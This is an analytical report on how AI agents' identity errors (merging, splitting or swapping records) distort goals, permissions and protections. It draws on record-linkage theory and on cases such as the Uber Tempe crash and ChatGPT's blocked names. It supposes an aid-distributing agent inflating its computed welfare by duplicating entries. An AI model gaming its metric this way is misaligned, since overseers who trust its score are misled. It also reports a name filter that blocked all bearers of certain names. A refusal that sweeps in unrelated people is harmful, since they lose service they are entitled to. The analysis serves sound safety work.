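# How goals, permissions and protections for particular people fail when an agent merges, splits or confuses identities

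## Records, entities and objectives that name someone

Entity resolution is the task of deciding which records are about the same person or thing. A record is one piece of evidence, such as a database row, a mention in an email or a camera's detection of an object. An entity is the person or thing the record is about. Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, trace the task to the 1940s and 50s and describe its use in counting the US population and the people killed in El Salvador's civil war. An AI agent that acts for people also has to do it, because many of its instructions concern particular individuals. When the agent changes how it groups records, an instruction can come to apply to someone else even though its wording hasn't changed.

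Suppose an AI office assistant has access to a company's mail, calendar and payments. The finance director gives it two standing instructions: Alex Chen may approve payments, and nothing about the launch may reach Alex Kumar, an outside investor who is selling shares and would be insider dealing if he sold them knowing the news. The first is a permission, which lets a particular person do something the assistant would otherwise refuse, and the second is a protection, which shields a particular person from something the assistant does freely for others. If a colleague then writes "email Alex about the launch", the assistant could break the protection by emailing Kumar.

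Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, use that request as their example. A binding links a word in an instruction, such as "Alex", to the entity the agent acts on. In a binding failure, the agent uses the right tool on the wrong target. They ran 60 tasks on five language models. No agent picked the wrong tool, but agents set up to act directly hit the wrong target in 24 to 26% of runs. The tasks were deliberately full of look-alikes, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens with ordinary office mail.

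### Groups of records

The assistant has only records about Alex Chen, and it may not be able to tell from them how many people they describe. Binette and Steorts print two entries from a public voter register in North Carolina that have the same full name, age, sex, race and place of birth but different registration numbers. The entries could belong to two women, or to one woman who moved and registered again.

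In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that even a highly capable agent is exactly as likely to act without asking when two records match as when one does, if nothing it can read differs between the two cases. They tested this with requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations fit the name. The newest Claude and GPT models acted in 93 to 100% of runs when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, but never acted when it reported a count of two.

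A small model is enough to describe what goes wrong. It has three parts:

- a set *R* of records;
- a partition *P* of *R*, which divides the records into groups so that each record lies in exactly one group, and each group stands for one supposed individual;
- a table *T*, which attaches goals, permissions and protections to groups.

*Scalable Entity Resolution Using Probabilistic Signatures on Parallel Databases* (2017) gives two conditions for a good partition. All the records in a group must have some entity in common, and the number of groups must be as small as possible. Without the second condition, an agent could satisfy the first by putting every record in its own group. The model is a simplification because a partition puts each record in only one group, even if the record concerns two people, as a calendar entry reading "Alex and Alex, 3 pm" does.

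Suppose the assistant has five records.

| Record | Content | In fact about |
|---|---|---|
| *r*1 | staff directory: Alex Chen, finance | Chen |
| *r*2 | email signed "Alex C.", approving an invoice | Chen |
| *r*3 | shareholder register: Alex Kumar | Kumar |
| *r*4 | letter from Alex Kumar about selling shares | Kumar |
| *r*5 | chat message from "alex", asking for a file | Chen |

The correct partition is {*r*1, *r*2, *r*5} and {*r*3, *r*4}. The permission is attached to the first group and the protection to the second. Three kinds of change can follow.

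| Change | Partition afterwards | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | {*r*1, *r*2, *r*3, *r*4, *r*5} | the agent treats two entities' records as one entity's |
| Split | {*r*1, *r*2}, {*r*5}, {*r*3, *r*4} | the agent treats one entity's records as two entities' |
| Swap | {*r*1, *r*2}, {*r*3, *r*4, *r*5} | a record of Chen's passes to Kumar |

A swap amounts to a split followed by a merge. It leaves the number of groups unchanged, so counting them won't reveal it. A reference can also switch groups while the records stay where they are, so that "Alex" in the director's instruction now leads to Kumar's group. The merge in the table produces a false merge, in which two people are treated as one, and the split produces a missed merge, in which one person is treated as two. Specialists in record linkage, which is entity resolution across databases, call these errors false matches and missed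 matches.

These changes are all ordinary. *End-to-End Entity Resolution for Big Data* (2019) describes methods that merge and split groups of records as new ones arrive, and that correct earlier errors in the process. Memory systems for language-model agents routinely merge entries. In the *H-Mem* (2026) design, the software compares each newly mentioned entity with those already in memory, first looking for an exact match with a compatible type and then for overlapping words and similar spelling. If the match is good enough, the software adds the new mention to the existing entry and stores its wording as an alias.

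Merging two groups of records does more than note that they concern one person. The philosopher P. F. Strawson pictured the mind as a machine with one card for each known individual. As Goodman (2024) retells it in *Mental Files*, when two cards turn out to be for the same individual, the machine copies both onto a new card and throws the originals away. After that, nothing shows which entry came from which card. *Mental Files and Identity* holds that linking is a different operation, which lets information flow between two files while keeping both. A link is easy to remove, but to undo a merge, an agent needs a trail back to the original records. *H-Mem* keeps such a trail so that the originals can be checked.

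### A mistake, a correction and a change in the world

Suppose the assistant also deals with two suppliers, Ash Ltd and Birch Ltd, and merges their records. It may have made a mistake, it may have noticed that both names always belonged to one company, or the two companies may have just combined. The partition changes in the same way each time, but the change is an error in the first case, a correction in the second and an update in the third.

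| Event | Partition before | Partition after |
|---|---|---|
| New mistake | right | wrong |
| Correction of an old mistake | wrong | right |
| Change in the world | right at the time | right now |

Logicians have long separated the last of these from the other two. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) reserves "update" for changing beliefs because the world has changed, and "revision" for changing them because of new information about an unchanged world. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* refines this by allowing the world to change during revision, as long as the truth of the statements used to describe it does not. "Ash and Birch are separate companies" becomes false on the day they combine, but "Ash and Birch were separate companies on 1 May" remains true. An agent that dates its records can therefore keep the old partition for old events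 and use the new one for new events, while an agent without dates has to overwrite the old partition.

It is hard for an agent to tell a real change in the objects it tracks from a mistake in its own tracking. Mininger and Laird (2019), in *Using Domain Knowledge to Correct Anchoring Errors in a Cognitive Architecture*, built a tabletop robot that keeps two lists of objects, one fed by its camera and one used for planning, and investigates when the lists disagree. If an object's label changes between two frames, the tracker may have made an error, or one object may have vanished just as another appeared. The robot can't tell which from the labels alone, so it also relies on background assumptions, including that objects do not merge, split or change size. Mininger and Laird acknowledge that cutting an apple with a knife would violate this assumption. It also often fails for companies, which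 merge, split and change size.

A correction can damage an objective while improving the agent's beliefs, so it deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Ritchie and Smith (2018), in *Confidentiality and linked data*, point out that a matcher which compares only records with the same family name will miss people who took a spouse's name on marriage. Suppose Alex Chen was once Alex Morgan, and the assistant has kept the Morgan records as a separate person. The director sees both names in the contact list and writes one rule that Chen may approve payments and another that Morgan, who has apparently left, may approve nothing. Later the assistant finds the marriage and merges the records. It now correctly treats Chen and Morgan as one person, but that person is both allowed and forbidden to approve payments, which the director never intended. Splitting the records again would only restore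 the error, so someone has to decide what the rules were for.

### Ways to store a target

An objective must identify the individual it concerns. There are roughly four ways to do this, and each makes the objective vulnerable to something different.

Names can be hard to match to entities for two reasons, which Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, call ambiguity (one name, several entities) and variability (one entity, several names). Neither problem is rare. Binette and Steorts report that over two thirds of authors in MEDLINE, a database of medical articles, share their name with at least one other author.

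The person that a description such as "the investor who is selling shares" refers to depends on the facts and on what the agent knows of them. Suppose Kumar is the only investor selling. The description no longer identifies one person if a second investor starts to sell, and it identifies nobody if Kumar finishes selling before anyone else starts.

An identifier, such as a staff number, may be safer, but it depends on an institution to keep it unique. Binette and Steorts strictly define a unique identifier as one that two records share exactly when they concern the same entity. OpenSanctions, which combines the world's sanctions lists into one database, changes an entry's identifier when it merges the entry with another. It lists the old identifiers beside the new one for six months (*Identifiers and de-duplication*). Users must follow that list to keep their stored references working. These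 references include "false positive exclusions", the notes by which a bank marks that a flagged match is mistaken. Such a note is a protection in the sense above, and it can stop working when the identifier it refers to is replaced, even if nobody changes the note.

The last way is to attach the objective to an internal node, the agent's own entry for the individual. Roboticists call the upkeep of such entries anchoring, which *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data* (Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2000) defines as creating and maintaining the correspondence between symbols and percepts of the same physical object. Which individual a node refers to depends wholly on how the agent sorts what it perceives. When Mininger and Laird's robot merges several entries, it keeps the label of one. In a system built that way, a rule tied to the surviving label would now cover everything merged into it, and a rule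 tied to a dropped label would refer to nothing. A bare language model may have no lasting entry at all. Sakata and colleagues found that in Llama-2 7B, an older model, the representations of the country Georgia and the US state Georgia were mixed together at the input and clearly separated eight layers later, because the model had used the surrounding text to distinguish them.

A deeper upheaval, in which the agent's whole picture of what exists changes, would put all four at risk.

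### The mayor

The right choice of storage depends on what the person giving the instruction wanted. Graff (2003), in *Desires, Scope and Tense*, discusses the sentence "Harry wants to meet the mayor of Kenai". Harry may want to meet a certain individual, "that very person", whether or not he knows that this person is the mayor. Philosophers call this a *de re* desire, a desire about the thing itself. Or he may want to meet the mayor "whoever that individual may turn out to be", which is a *de dicto* desire, about whoever fits the words. Graff also distinguishes the person who is mayor now from the person who is mayor when the meeting takes place. She ends up doubting that the grammar contains all these readings, but an agent still has to choose between them.

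Suppose the director tells the assistant on Monday to "give the flood report to the mayor on Friday", and on Wednesday the mayor is voted out and replaced. On the *de re* reading, the report should go to the person who was mayor on Monday. On the *de dicto* reading, with Friday as the relevant day, it should go to the new mayor, so the change of recipient is not an error. A description suits the *de dicto* reading and a name or identifier suits the *de re* one, but people are careless about this, and the director may have said "the mayor" while thinking of an old friend who held the office.

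A *de dicto* objective still depends on the partition, because the agent must use its records to find whoever fits the description. *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the standard example, which comes from W. V. Quine. Ralph knows a man called Ortcutt in two ways, as the respectable mayor and as a figure in a trench coat whom he saw sneaking about at night, and does not realise that they are the same man. He believes that the figure is a spy and that the mayor is not. In this report's terms, Ralph has a missed merge. An agent in his position, with orders to guard the mayor and follow the man in the trench coat, would guard and follow the same person. Quine concluded that it makes no sense to ask what Ralph believes of Ortcutt himself, apart from any way of picking him out, but other philosophers reject that conclusion.

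### The same goal, different conduct

*P*(*r*) denotes the group that contains record *r*. To choose a rule for *r*, the agent finds this group and reads its row in the table *T*, so the rule it applies is *T*(*P*(*r*)). An overseer who checks every line of *T* and finds it unchanged has not checked *P*, which also determines the agent's behaviour.

The other half is also harder to inspect, because the error may not be written down as a belief, "Chen is Kumar", that someone could find and delete. Goodman explains why. A thinker who combines two beliefs about one person has to presume that they concern the same person. Writing that presumption down as a further belief does not help, because the thinker must then presume that "Chen" in the new belief is the Chen of the old one, and so on without end. At some point the presumption has to consist in the mind storing the beliefs in one file. A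 false merge can likewise consist only in where the records are stored.

*P* can also change when the evidence about a person does not. Most matchers turn the resemblance between records into a probability or a yes-or-no answer, but that answer can also depend on how many records the matcher sees. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, tested this on records of 266 French companies and public bodies. They asked language models whether a new record belonged to a group, varying only the number of correct records shown from that group. When shown sixteen records instead of one, six open models wrongly accepted a similarly named outsider 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points more often. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 24 and 22 points more often. The effect did not appear in Czech and Bulgarian data, where a single record with a full address already identified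 the company.

One false merge also made the next more likely. Han and colleagues took groups of four correct records and replaced one record in each with an outsider's. This raised the rate at which Qwen3-32B accepted the outsider's other records from 33% to 65%. If the assistant's matcher behaves this way, one stray message from Kumar in Chen's group makes the matcher more likely to add Kumar's other messages, and each would gain permission to approve payments.

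## What a merge, a split or a swap does to a goal, a permission and a protection

If the assistant files a message from Kumar under Chen, Kumar gains Chen's permission and loses his own protection. The assistant may then make a payment that only Kumar approved, or send the launch news to an address of Kumar's that the director's protection doesn't cover. It should refuse to do either.

This happens because the assistant refuses to pay when it finds no permission, but goes ahead and sends when it finds no protection. A missing rule therefore has opposite effects depending on whether it is a permission or a protection, and so does a misplaced one.

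| | Rule missing where it belongs | Rule present where it doesn't belong |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | wrongly refuses | wrongly acts |
| Protection | wrongly acts | wrongly refuses |

When a group *G* splits into *G*1 and *G*2, one part normally keeps the old row in the table *T* and the other starts without one, so *T*(*G*1) = *T*(*G*) but *T*(*G*2) is empty. A merge that keeps both groups' rules gives the combined group *T*(*G*) ∪ *T*(*H*), so no rule disappears, but each rule now also covers another person's records. If the partition was right before the change, the more serious failure for a protection is a split, which exposes the protected person, and for a permission it is a merge, which lets a stranger use it. The other two failures only lock out a permission-holder or shield a stranger.

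### The nine combinations

Suppose the director also gives the assistant the goal of keeping Chen's meetings below 20 hours a week. The table assumes that a merge keeps both people's rules and that a split leaves the rule with one part.

| | Goal: keep Chen's meetings below 20 hours | Permission: Chen may approve payments | Protection: no launch news to Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge of Chen and Kumar | Kumar's meetings count as Chen's, so the assistant cancels too many | Kumar can approve payments | Chen stops getting launch news |
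| Split of the person the rule names | some of Chen's meetings go uncounted | the assistant refuses some of Chen's approvals | launch news reaches Kumar at one of his addresses |
| Swap of a record between them | some meetings count towards the wrong person | Kumar gains the permission, or Chen loses it, for that record | Kumar loses the protection, or Chen comes under it, for that record |

For the goal, suppose Chen has 18 hours of meetings and Kumar has 5. After a merge, the assistant counts 23 and cancels three hours that it should have left alone. If Chen instead has 24 hours, but a split puts 15 under one entry and 9 under another, the assistant finds nobody above the limit and cancels nothing. A swap moves hours from one person's count to the other's, so it can cause either mistake.

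Unlike permissions and protections, goals don't always fail in the same direction. If the director had asked for at least 20 hours of something, the merge would have made the assistant stop too early, and the split would have made it carry on too long.

The permission fails more predictably. After a merge, Kumar can access the company's account by email. An impostor who poses as an agent's owner is trying to cause the same false merge. After a split, Chen can still approve invoices by email, but the assistant treats Chen's chat account, "alex", as a stranger's and refuses approvals sent from it.

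A split defeats the protection only if it divides Kumar's records. Suppose his letter about selling shares gives a private email address, and the assistant files the letter under a new entry. The rule that keeps launch news from him stays with the entry from the shareholder register, so a mailing about the launch can go to the private address. A merge with Chen is milder. It stops launch news from reaching a finance employee who may need it.

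The effect of a swap depends on its direction. If the agent moves Chen's chat account to Kumar's group, Chen can no longer approve payments from it or get launch news through it, so both errors are refusals. If the agent moves Kumar's private address to Chen's group, Kumar can approve payments from it and receive the news there, so moving one record breaks both of the director's rules. If the agent instead switches the reference in the payment rule to Kumar's group, Kumar gains the whole permission and Chen loses it.

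These failures also differ in how likely anyone is to report them. Chen will probably complain about a refused payment. Kumar has good reason to keep quiet about a permission or news that he shouldn't have, and Chen may never notice the missing emails. An overseer who relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly from people who were refused something they had permission to do, and may loosen the matching in response, which makes the more dangerous kind of merge more likely.

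### When the merge keeps only one set of rules

Software that keeps only one label after a merge, as Mininger and Laird's robot does, can lose the other entry's rules. A merge can therefore also remove a protection from someone who should have it.

| Rules the merged entry keeps | Error about payments | Error about launch news |
|---|---|---|
| Both people's | Kumar can approve them | Chen doesn't get it |
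| Only Chen's | Kumar can approve them | Kumar gets it |
| Only Kumar's | Chen can't approve them | Chen doesn't get it |
| Neither's | Chen can't approve them | Kumar gets it |

Every row contains two errors, and no way of combining the rules would remove them. Chen and Kumar should get different answers about payments and about launch news, but a merged entry gives them the same answer. For each rule, the assistant must therefore be wrong about one of them, and the designer can choose only which one.

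The second row is the worst for this company because the assistant wrongly acts in both cases. This could happen by accident if the software keeps the rules of the older or longer entry and that entry is Chen's. A more cautious design would keep a protection if either entry had it, but a permission only if both did. Here, the assistant would then refuse in both cases, just as it would if the software kept only Kumar's rules.

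The same caution is a reason to copy a protection to both parts after a split, but to leave a permission only with the part that has the best evidence for it. If the split was a mistake, Kumar stays protected at all his addresses. If it corrected an earlier false merge, the copied protection means that a stranger misses the launch news for a while.

This design can cause significant losses. If Chen is the only person who can approve an urgent payment, a refusal could cost the company more than a brief risk of fraud would. How sure the assistant should be before it merges identities depends on such losses. Refusal is also cautious only when doing nothing is safe, and doing nothing is often unsafe for a machine already in motion.

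### Goals that add up welfare

A goal that names nobody in particular can still depend on the partition. For example, an agent that distributes aid might aim to maximize the total welfare of everyone on its list. This goal depends on the partition because the list has one entry for each supposed person.

In the simplest case, three people each have a welfare of 10, and the agent stores one number per entry. The right total is 30. If the agent merges two people into one entry, it undercounts and gets 20, and if it splits one person into two entries, it double-counts that person and gets 40.

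The errors also change what the agent does. Suppose it has 12 food parcels for Ann, Ben and Cara, and each person's welfare is the square root of the number of parcels they receive. Each extra parcel then helps less than the one before, so the best plan is to give everyone the same number. An agent with the right partition gives each person four. If it has merged Ben and Cara, it gives six to Ann and six to the merged entry, which Ben and Cara have to share. If it has instead split Ann into two entries, it gives three parcels to each of the four entries, so Ann gets six.

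| Partition | Parcels for Ann, Ben and Cara | Total the agent computes | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4, 4, 4 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Ben and Cara merged | 6, 3, 3 | 4.90 | 5.91 |
| Ann split in two | 6, 3, 3 | 6.93 | 5.91 |

The two mistakes lead to the same distribution: Ben and Cara each lose a quarter of their food, whether the agent undercounts them or double-counts Ann. The agent's own score is too low in one case and too high in the other, so it is a poor guide to whether anything has gone wrong. The true total falls by less than two per cent, so someone who watched only that figure could easily miss Ben and Cara's losses.

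Averaging doesn't help. If Ann has a welfare of 10 and Ben and Cara have 4 each, the average is 6. The average rises to 7 if the agent either merges Ben and Cara or splits Ann.

An agent that pursues the computed total and can edit its own list would also gain from creating duplicates, even if nobody were better fed. Splitting each of the three people into two entries with two parcels each gives a computed total of 8.49, but everyone still receives four parcels and the true total is still 6. If the total measured suffering and the agent had to reduce it, the agent would gain from merging people instead.

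### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash.

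The system classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted where the object would go from its tracking history (the places where the system had already detected it) and a goal typical of its class, such as travelling along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the earlier history. An object in the class "other" had no goal either, and the system treated it as standing still.

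| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (by radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (by lidar, a laser sensor) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | static after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
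| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The woman was walking across the road, but the system never predicted that she would cross it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the system recognised an emergency for the first time.

This was a split, and it made the protection fail in the way that splits do. All the detections came from one woman, but after each change of class the system predicted her path as if she had only just appeared. The car still had instructions to avoid anything whose predicted path crossed its own. But it needed her position at several moments to predict a crossing, and the split left it with only one, which is compatible with any speed and any direction, so the car drove on.

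The system may have kept one continuous track of the pedestrian and only left the older part out of its predictions. According to the NTSB, it "continued to track the pedestrian until the crash". An engineer who searched the list of tracked objects for a split might not have found one, although the effect on the prediction was the same as if the track had been split.

It is hard to say how much the lost history mattered. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the class had stayed the same long enough for the system to use some history, but it still predicted the wrong path because it assumed that a vehicle or a bicycle would follow the lane. That counts against blaming the crash on identity alone. But the usable history went back only 0.3 and 0.1 seconds, and a person on foot hardly moves in that time.

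Uber's design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, it had built in a one-second pause, called action suppression. During this pause the system held back its braking while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash. The design ruled out braking hard only to make a crash less severe, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

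From six seconds before the impact until about one second before it, the operator was looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against their complacency, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The lost history was one of the technical limitations whose risks, in the Board's view, Uber had not managed adequately, but the Board didn't list it as a separate factor.

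A simulation by Volvo, which made the car, also suggests that the identity failure was only one cause of the crash. The car's built-in emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In the simulation, this braking avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

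Uber later changed the software to keep using an object's earlier positions after its class changes, and removed action suppression. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a test in which Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to Uber, this version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Because the version included several changes, the test doesn't show what keeping the earlier positions would have achieved alone.

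### ChatGPT and the name David Mayer

In late November 2024, users noticed that OpenAI's ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer" and instead showed an error message and ended the conversation. Tests for 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* produced the same error with the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Spelling a name backwards and asking ChatGPT to read it from right to left did not avoid the block. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) adds Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The block applied whatever the conversation was about, but only in ChatGPT. Software developers who reached OpenAI's models by other routes could use the names.

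A filter of this kind merges people without comparing their records. It applies a rule to a string of letters, so the rule covers everyone with that name. The filter may have been meant to protect one Brian Hood from false statements, but it stopped ChatGPT from discussing anyone called Brian Hood.

OpenAI confirmed very little of this. According to Ars Technica, the company told the *Guardian* that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer. OpenAI lifted that block in early December. A spokesperson quoted in The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, but that the company did not comment on individual cases. OpenAI gave no reason for blocking any of the other names.

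Reporters inferred the rest. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery. He had actually exposed misconduct by others. In April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica suggests this may be when the first name filter appeared. Turley had publicly complained that ChatGPT had invented a harassment scandal about him. Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, had explained online how to ask OpenAI to delete personal data.

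The pattern is suggestive but incomplete. Zittrain said he had never asked to be excluded, and Ars Technica found that ChatGPT would still write the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* dismisses the explanations as speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the *Ars Technica* article, replied on Techdirt that the cause was known to be a hard-coded filter dating from the settlement with Hood. Both are partly right, because the chatbot's behaviour is good evidence that a filter existed but weak evidence of why each name was on it.

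It is also unclear which David Mayer the tool had flagged, if it had flagged any particular one. Techdirt calls a theatre historian in Manchester "one likely culprit". A Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had once used the name David Mayer as an alias. The New York Times reports that, according to the historian's family, he then had travel plans thwarted, payments frozen and academic correspondence blocked, and the trouble lasted until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the filter, and nobody has shown that it was.

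His trouble with the watch list is still a clear false merge, and it shows how the word "shields" can mislead. A ban has the same structure as a protection, since both block something an institution would otherwise do. When a merge spreads a ban to a stranger, the result is again a refusal, but this one stops the stranger from travelling or making a payment. The table of failures sorts errors by whether the agent wrongly acts or wrongly refuses, and a wrongful refusal can do serious harm.

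The ChatGPT filter did milder harm of the same kind. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Strangers could also stop other people's conversations, because anyone could set off the protection by writing the name. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint lettering inside a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture.

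### Another man's convictions

In other cases a merge spreads false information, and the harm comes from people who act on it. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax in Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after Google's AI Overview, a generated summary that often appears above its search results, described him as a convicted sex offender. Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him* reports that the summary attributed several offences to him, including sexual assault and internet luring, and described him as listed on the national sex offender registry. These claims were all false, and the First Nation apologised publicly for acting on them.

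MacIsaac said that the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Godin, in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler*, also traces them to a different person, from Newfoundland. Google said more generally, in a public statement, that its features sometimes "misinterpret web content or miss some context" and that it uses such examples to improve them. The false merge is the most likely explanation, but there is no public account of how the software made it.

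MacIsaac's lawsuit against Google might have revealed that. He sued in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million, arguing, as the broadcaster CKOM reported, that the company was liable for the summary's "defective design". He then dropped the case. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that a notice of discontinuance dated 29 July gave no reason, and that no court had tested any of the claims.

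The concert's organisers applied their own standard to the person the summary described, so all of this could happen without Google's software having any rule about MacIsaac. A rule such as "don't book anyone with a conviction of this kind" covers people by description, and it applies as soon as one item in a person's file matches. Merging files can only add items, so it brings more people under the rule.

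A split does the opposite. Suppose a sports club lets anyone coach children unless their file shows a conviction. One applicant's records are in two files, and the conviction is in the file under a former surname. The club checks only the other file, finds nothing and lets the applicant coach. This fits the table, although the split appears to grant a permission rather than remove one. The club allows coaching by default, so what it attaches to a person is a ban, and a split hides a ban just as it hides a protection. Which way a rule fails depends on what the agent does when it finds nothing on file, whatever the rule is called.

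## The view that these are matching errors to be managed by probability and cost

A statistician who links databases would see little in these failures that needs a new theory. A chat account either belongs to Alex Chen or it doesn't, whatever the assistant has on file. The assistant can use names, birth dates and addresses to estimate the probability that it does. If its estimates are calibrated, about 45% of the pairs of records it gives a probability of 0.45 concern the same person. The finance director then only has to say how bad each kind of error is, and the assistant can calculate the best action. On this view, changing the partition doesn't change the director's rules. The assistant guessed wrong about who is who, and it needs better guesses and a sensible policy for acting on them.

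### From agreements to odds

In *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (1959), Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues used a computer to match 34,138 births in British Columbia in 1955 with 114,471 marriages there over ten years, so that they could follow families through Canadian public records. The two files had no shared number to connect them, and in about one true pair in ten the records differed in some detail, such as the spelling of a surname.

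In their scheme, an agreement counts for more the less often it happens by chance. If a birth record and a marriage record both give British Columbia as the birthplace of husband and wife, that is weak evidence that they concern the same couple. If both give Switzerland for him and New Zealand for her, the evidence is strong. The weight of an agreement or disagreement is

log₂ *p*L − log₂ *p*F,

where *p*L is how often it occurs in true pairs and *p*F is how often it occurs in accidental ones. The weights add up, and a total of 10 multiplies the odds of a match by about 1,000. The computer found 98.3% of the possible links, and 0.7% of the links it made were false.

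Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, turned this into a general theory. They write γ for the pattern of agreements and disagreements between two records, *m*(γ) for the probability of that pattern when the records concern the same entity, and *u*(γ) for its probability when they don't. The likelihood ratio *m*(γ)/*u*(γ) measures how strongly the pattern favours a match. Under their rule, the computer links the records if the ratio is above an upper threshold, keeps them apart if it is below a lower one, and passes them to a human reviewer as a "possible link" if it falls in between.

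Fellegi and Sunter prove that, within set limits on the rates of false links and missed links, no other rule leaves fewer pairs to check by hand. The patterns with the highest ratios yield the most true links for each false one, so the computer should link those pairs first and continue down the list until it reaches the limit on false links. By the same reasoning, it should keep apart the pairs with the lowest ratios first and work up until it reaches the limit on missed links.

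Fellegi and Sunter's proof doesn't depend on how common matches are or how much loss an error causes. They point out that both would matter to someone who wanted to minimise a general loss. An agent that acts for people is in that position, so it also needs the prior odds of a match and the losses from errors.

### One pair, two answers

Suppose the director adds that no information about an internal audit of the finance department may reach Alex Chen. Chen now has both a permission and a protection. A new entry then appears in the assistant's contact list, with Chen's name and year of birth but a different city. Before comparing any details, the assistant estimates the odds that the entry is Chen's at 1 to 10,000.

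| Comparison | Probability if same person | Probability if different people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 |
| Birth year agrees | 0.98 | 0.0125 | 78.4 |
| City disagrees | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The three ratios multiply to about 8,276, so the odds after the comparison are 8,276 to 10,000, or about 0.83 to 1. This is a probability of 0.83/1.83, or about 0.45.

Suppose that wrongly refusing has a cost of 1 and wrongly acting has a cost of 20. Let *p* be the probability that the new entry is Chen's.

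Extending the permission to the new entry risks paying on a stranger's word, at an expected cost of 20(1 − *p*), while not extending it risks refusing Chen, at an expected cost of *p*. The assistant should therefore extend the permission only if *p* is above 20/21, or about 0.95. For the protection, a missed match is the worse error. Not extending the protection risks sending Chen the audit news, at an expected cost of 20*p*, while extending it risks withholding the news from a stranger, at an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The assistant should therefore extend the protection whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 0.05.

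At 0.45, the assistant should therefore treat the two records as two people when it handles payments and as one person when it handles audit news.

| How the assistant treats the records | Expected cost, payments | Expected cost, audit news | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one person for both rules | 10.94 | 0.55 | 11.49 |
| As two people for both rules | 0.45 | 9.06 | 9.51 |
| As two people for payments, one for audit news | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

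A database that can only mark two records as merged or separate can't store the option in the last row, which has about a tenth of the cost of either alternative. A merged entry that keeps only protections wouldn't work either, because Chen could then no longer approve payments from his own account. In the terms of the earlier model, each rule needs its own partition. With these costs, the two rules need different partitions whenever *p* is between 0.05 and 0.95, so this isn't a rare borderline case.

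Tepping (1968), in *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records*, came close to this conclusion. He noticed that a false link might cost more for some records than for others, and advised treating each kind as a separate linkage problem. In his example, a magazine publisher's subscriber list, the staff estimated that a false link cost $6.01 and a missed match $2.59. If linking and not linking were the only options, linking two records would have the lower expected cost when the probability that they matched was above 0.70.

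Tepping also allowed provisional actions, in which the publisher treats two records as linked or separate while it looks for more information. The cheapest policy was then to link outright above a match probability of 0.92, link provisionally between 0.64 and 0.92, separate provisionally between 0.19 and 0.64, and separate outright below 0.19. On a sample of about 10,000 subscription orders, he estimated that choosing actions by cost would cut the total cost from about $1,800 to $950. Provisional actions suit an agent better than setting pairs aside for review, because the assistant has to either pay or not pay while it waits for the director's answer.

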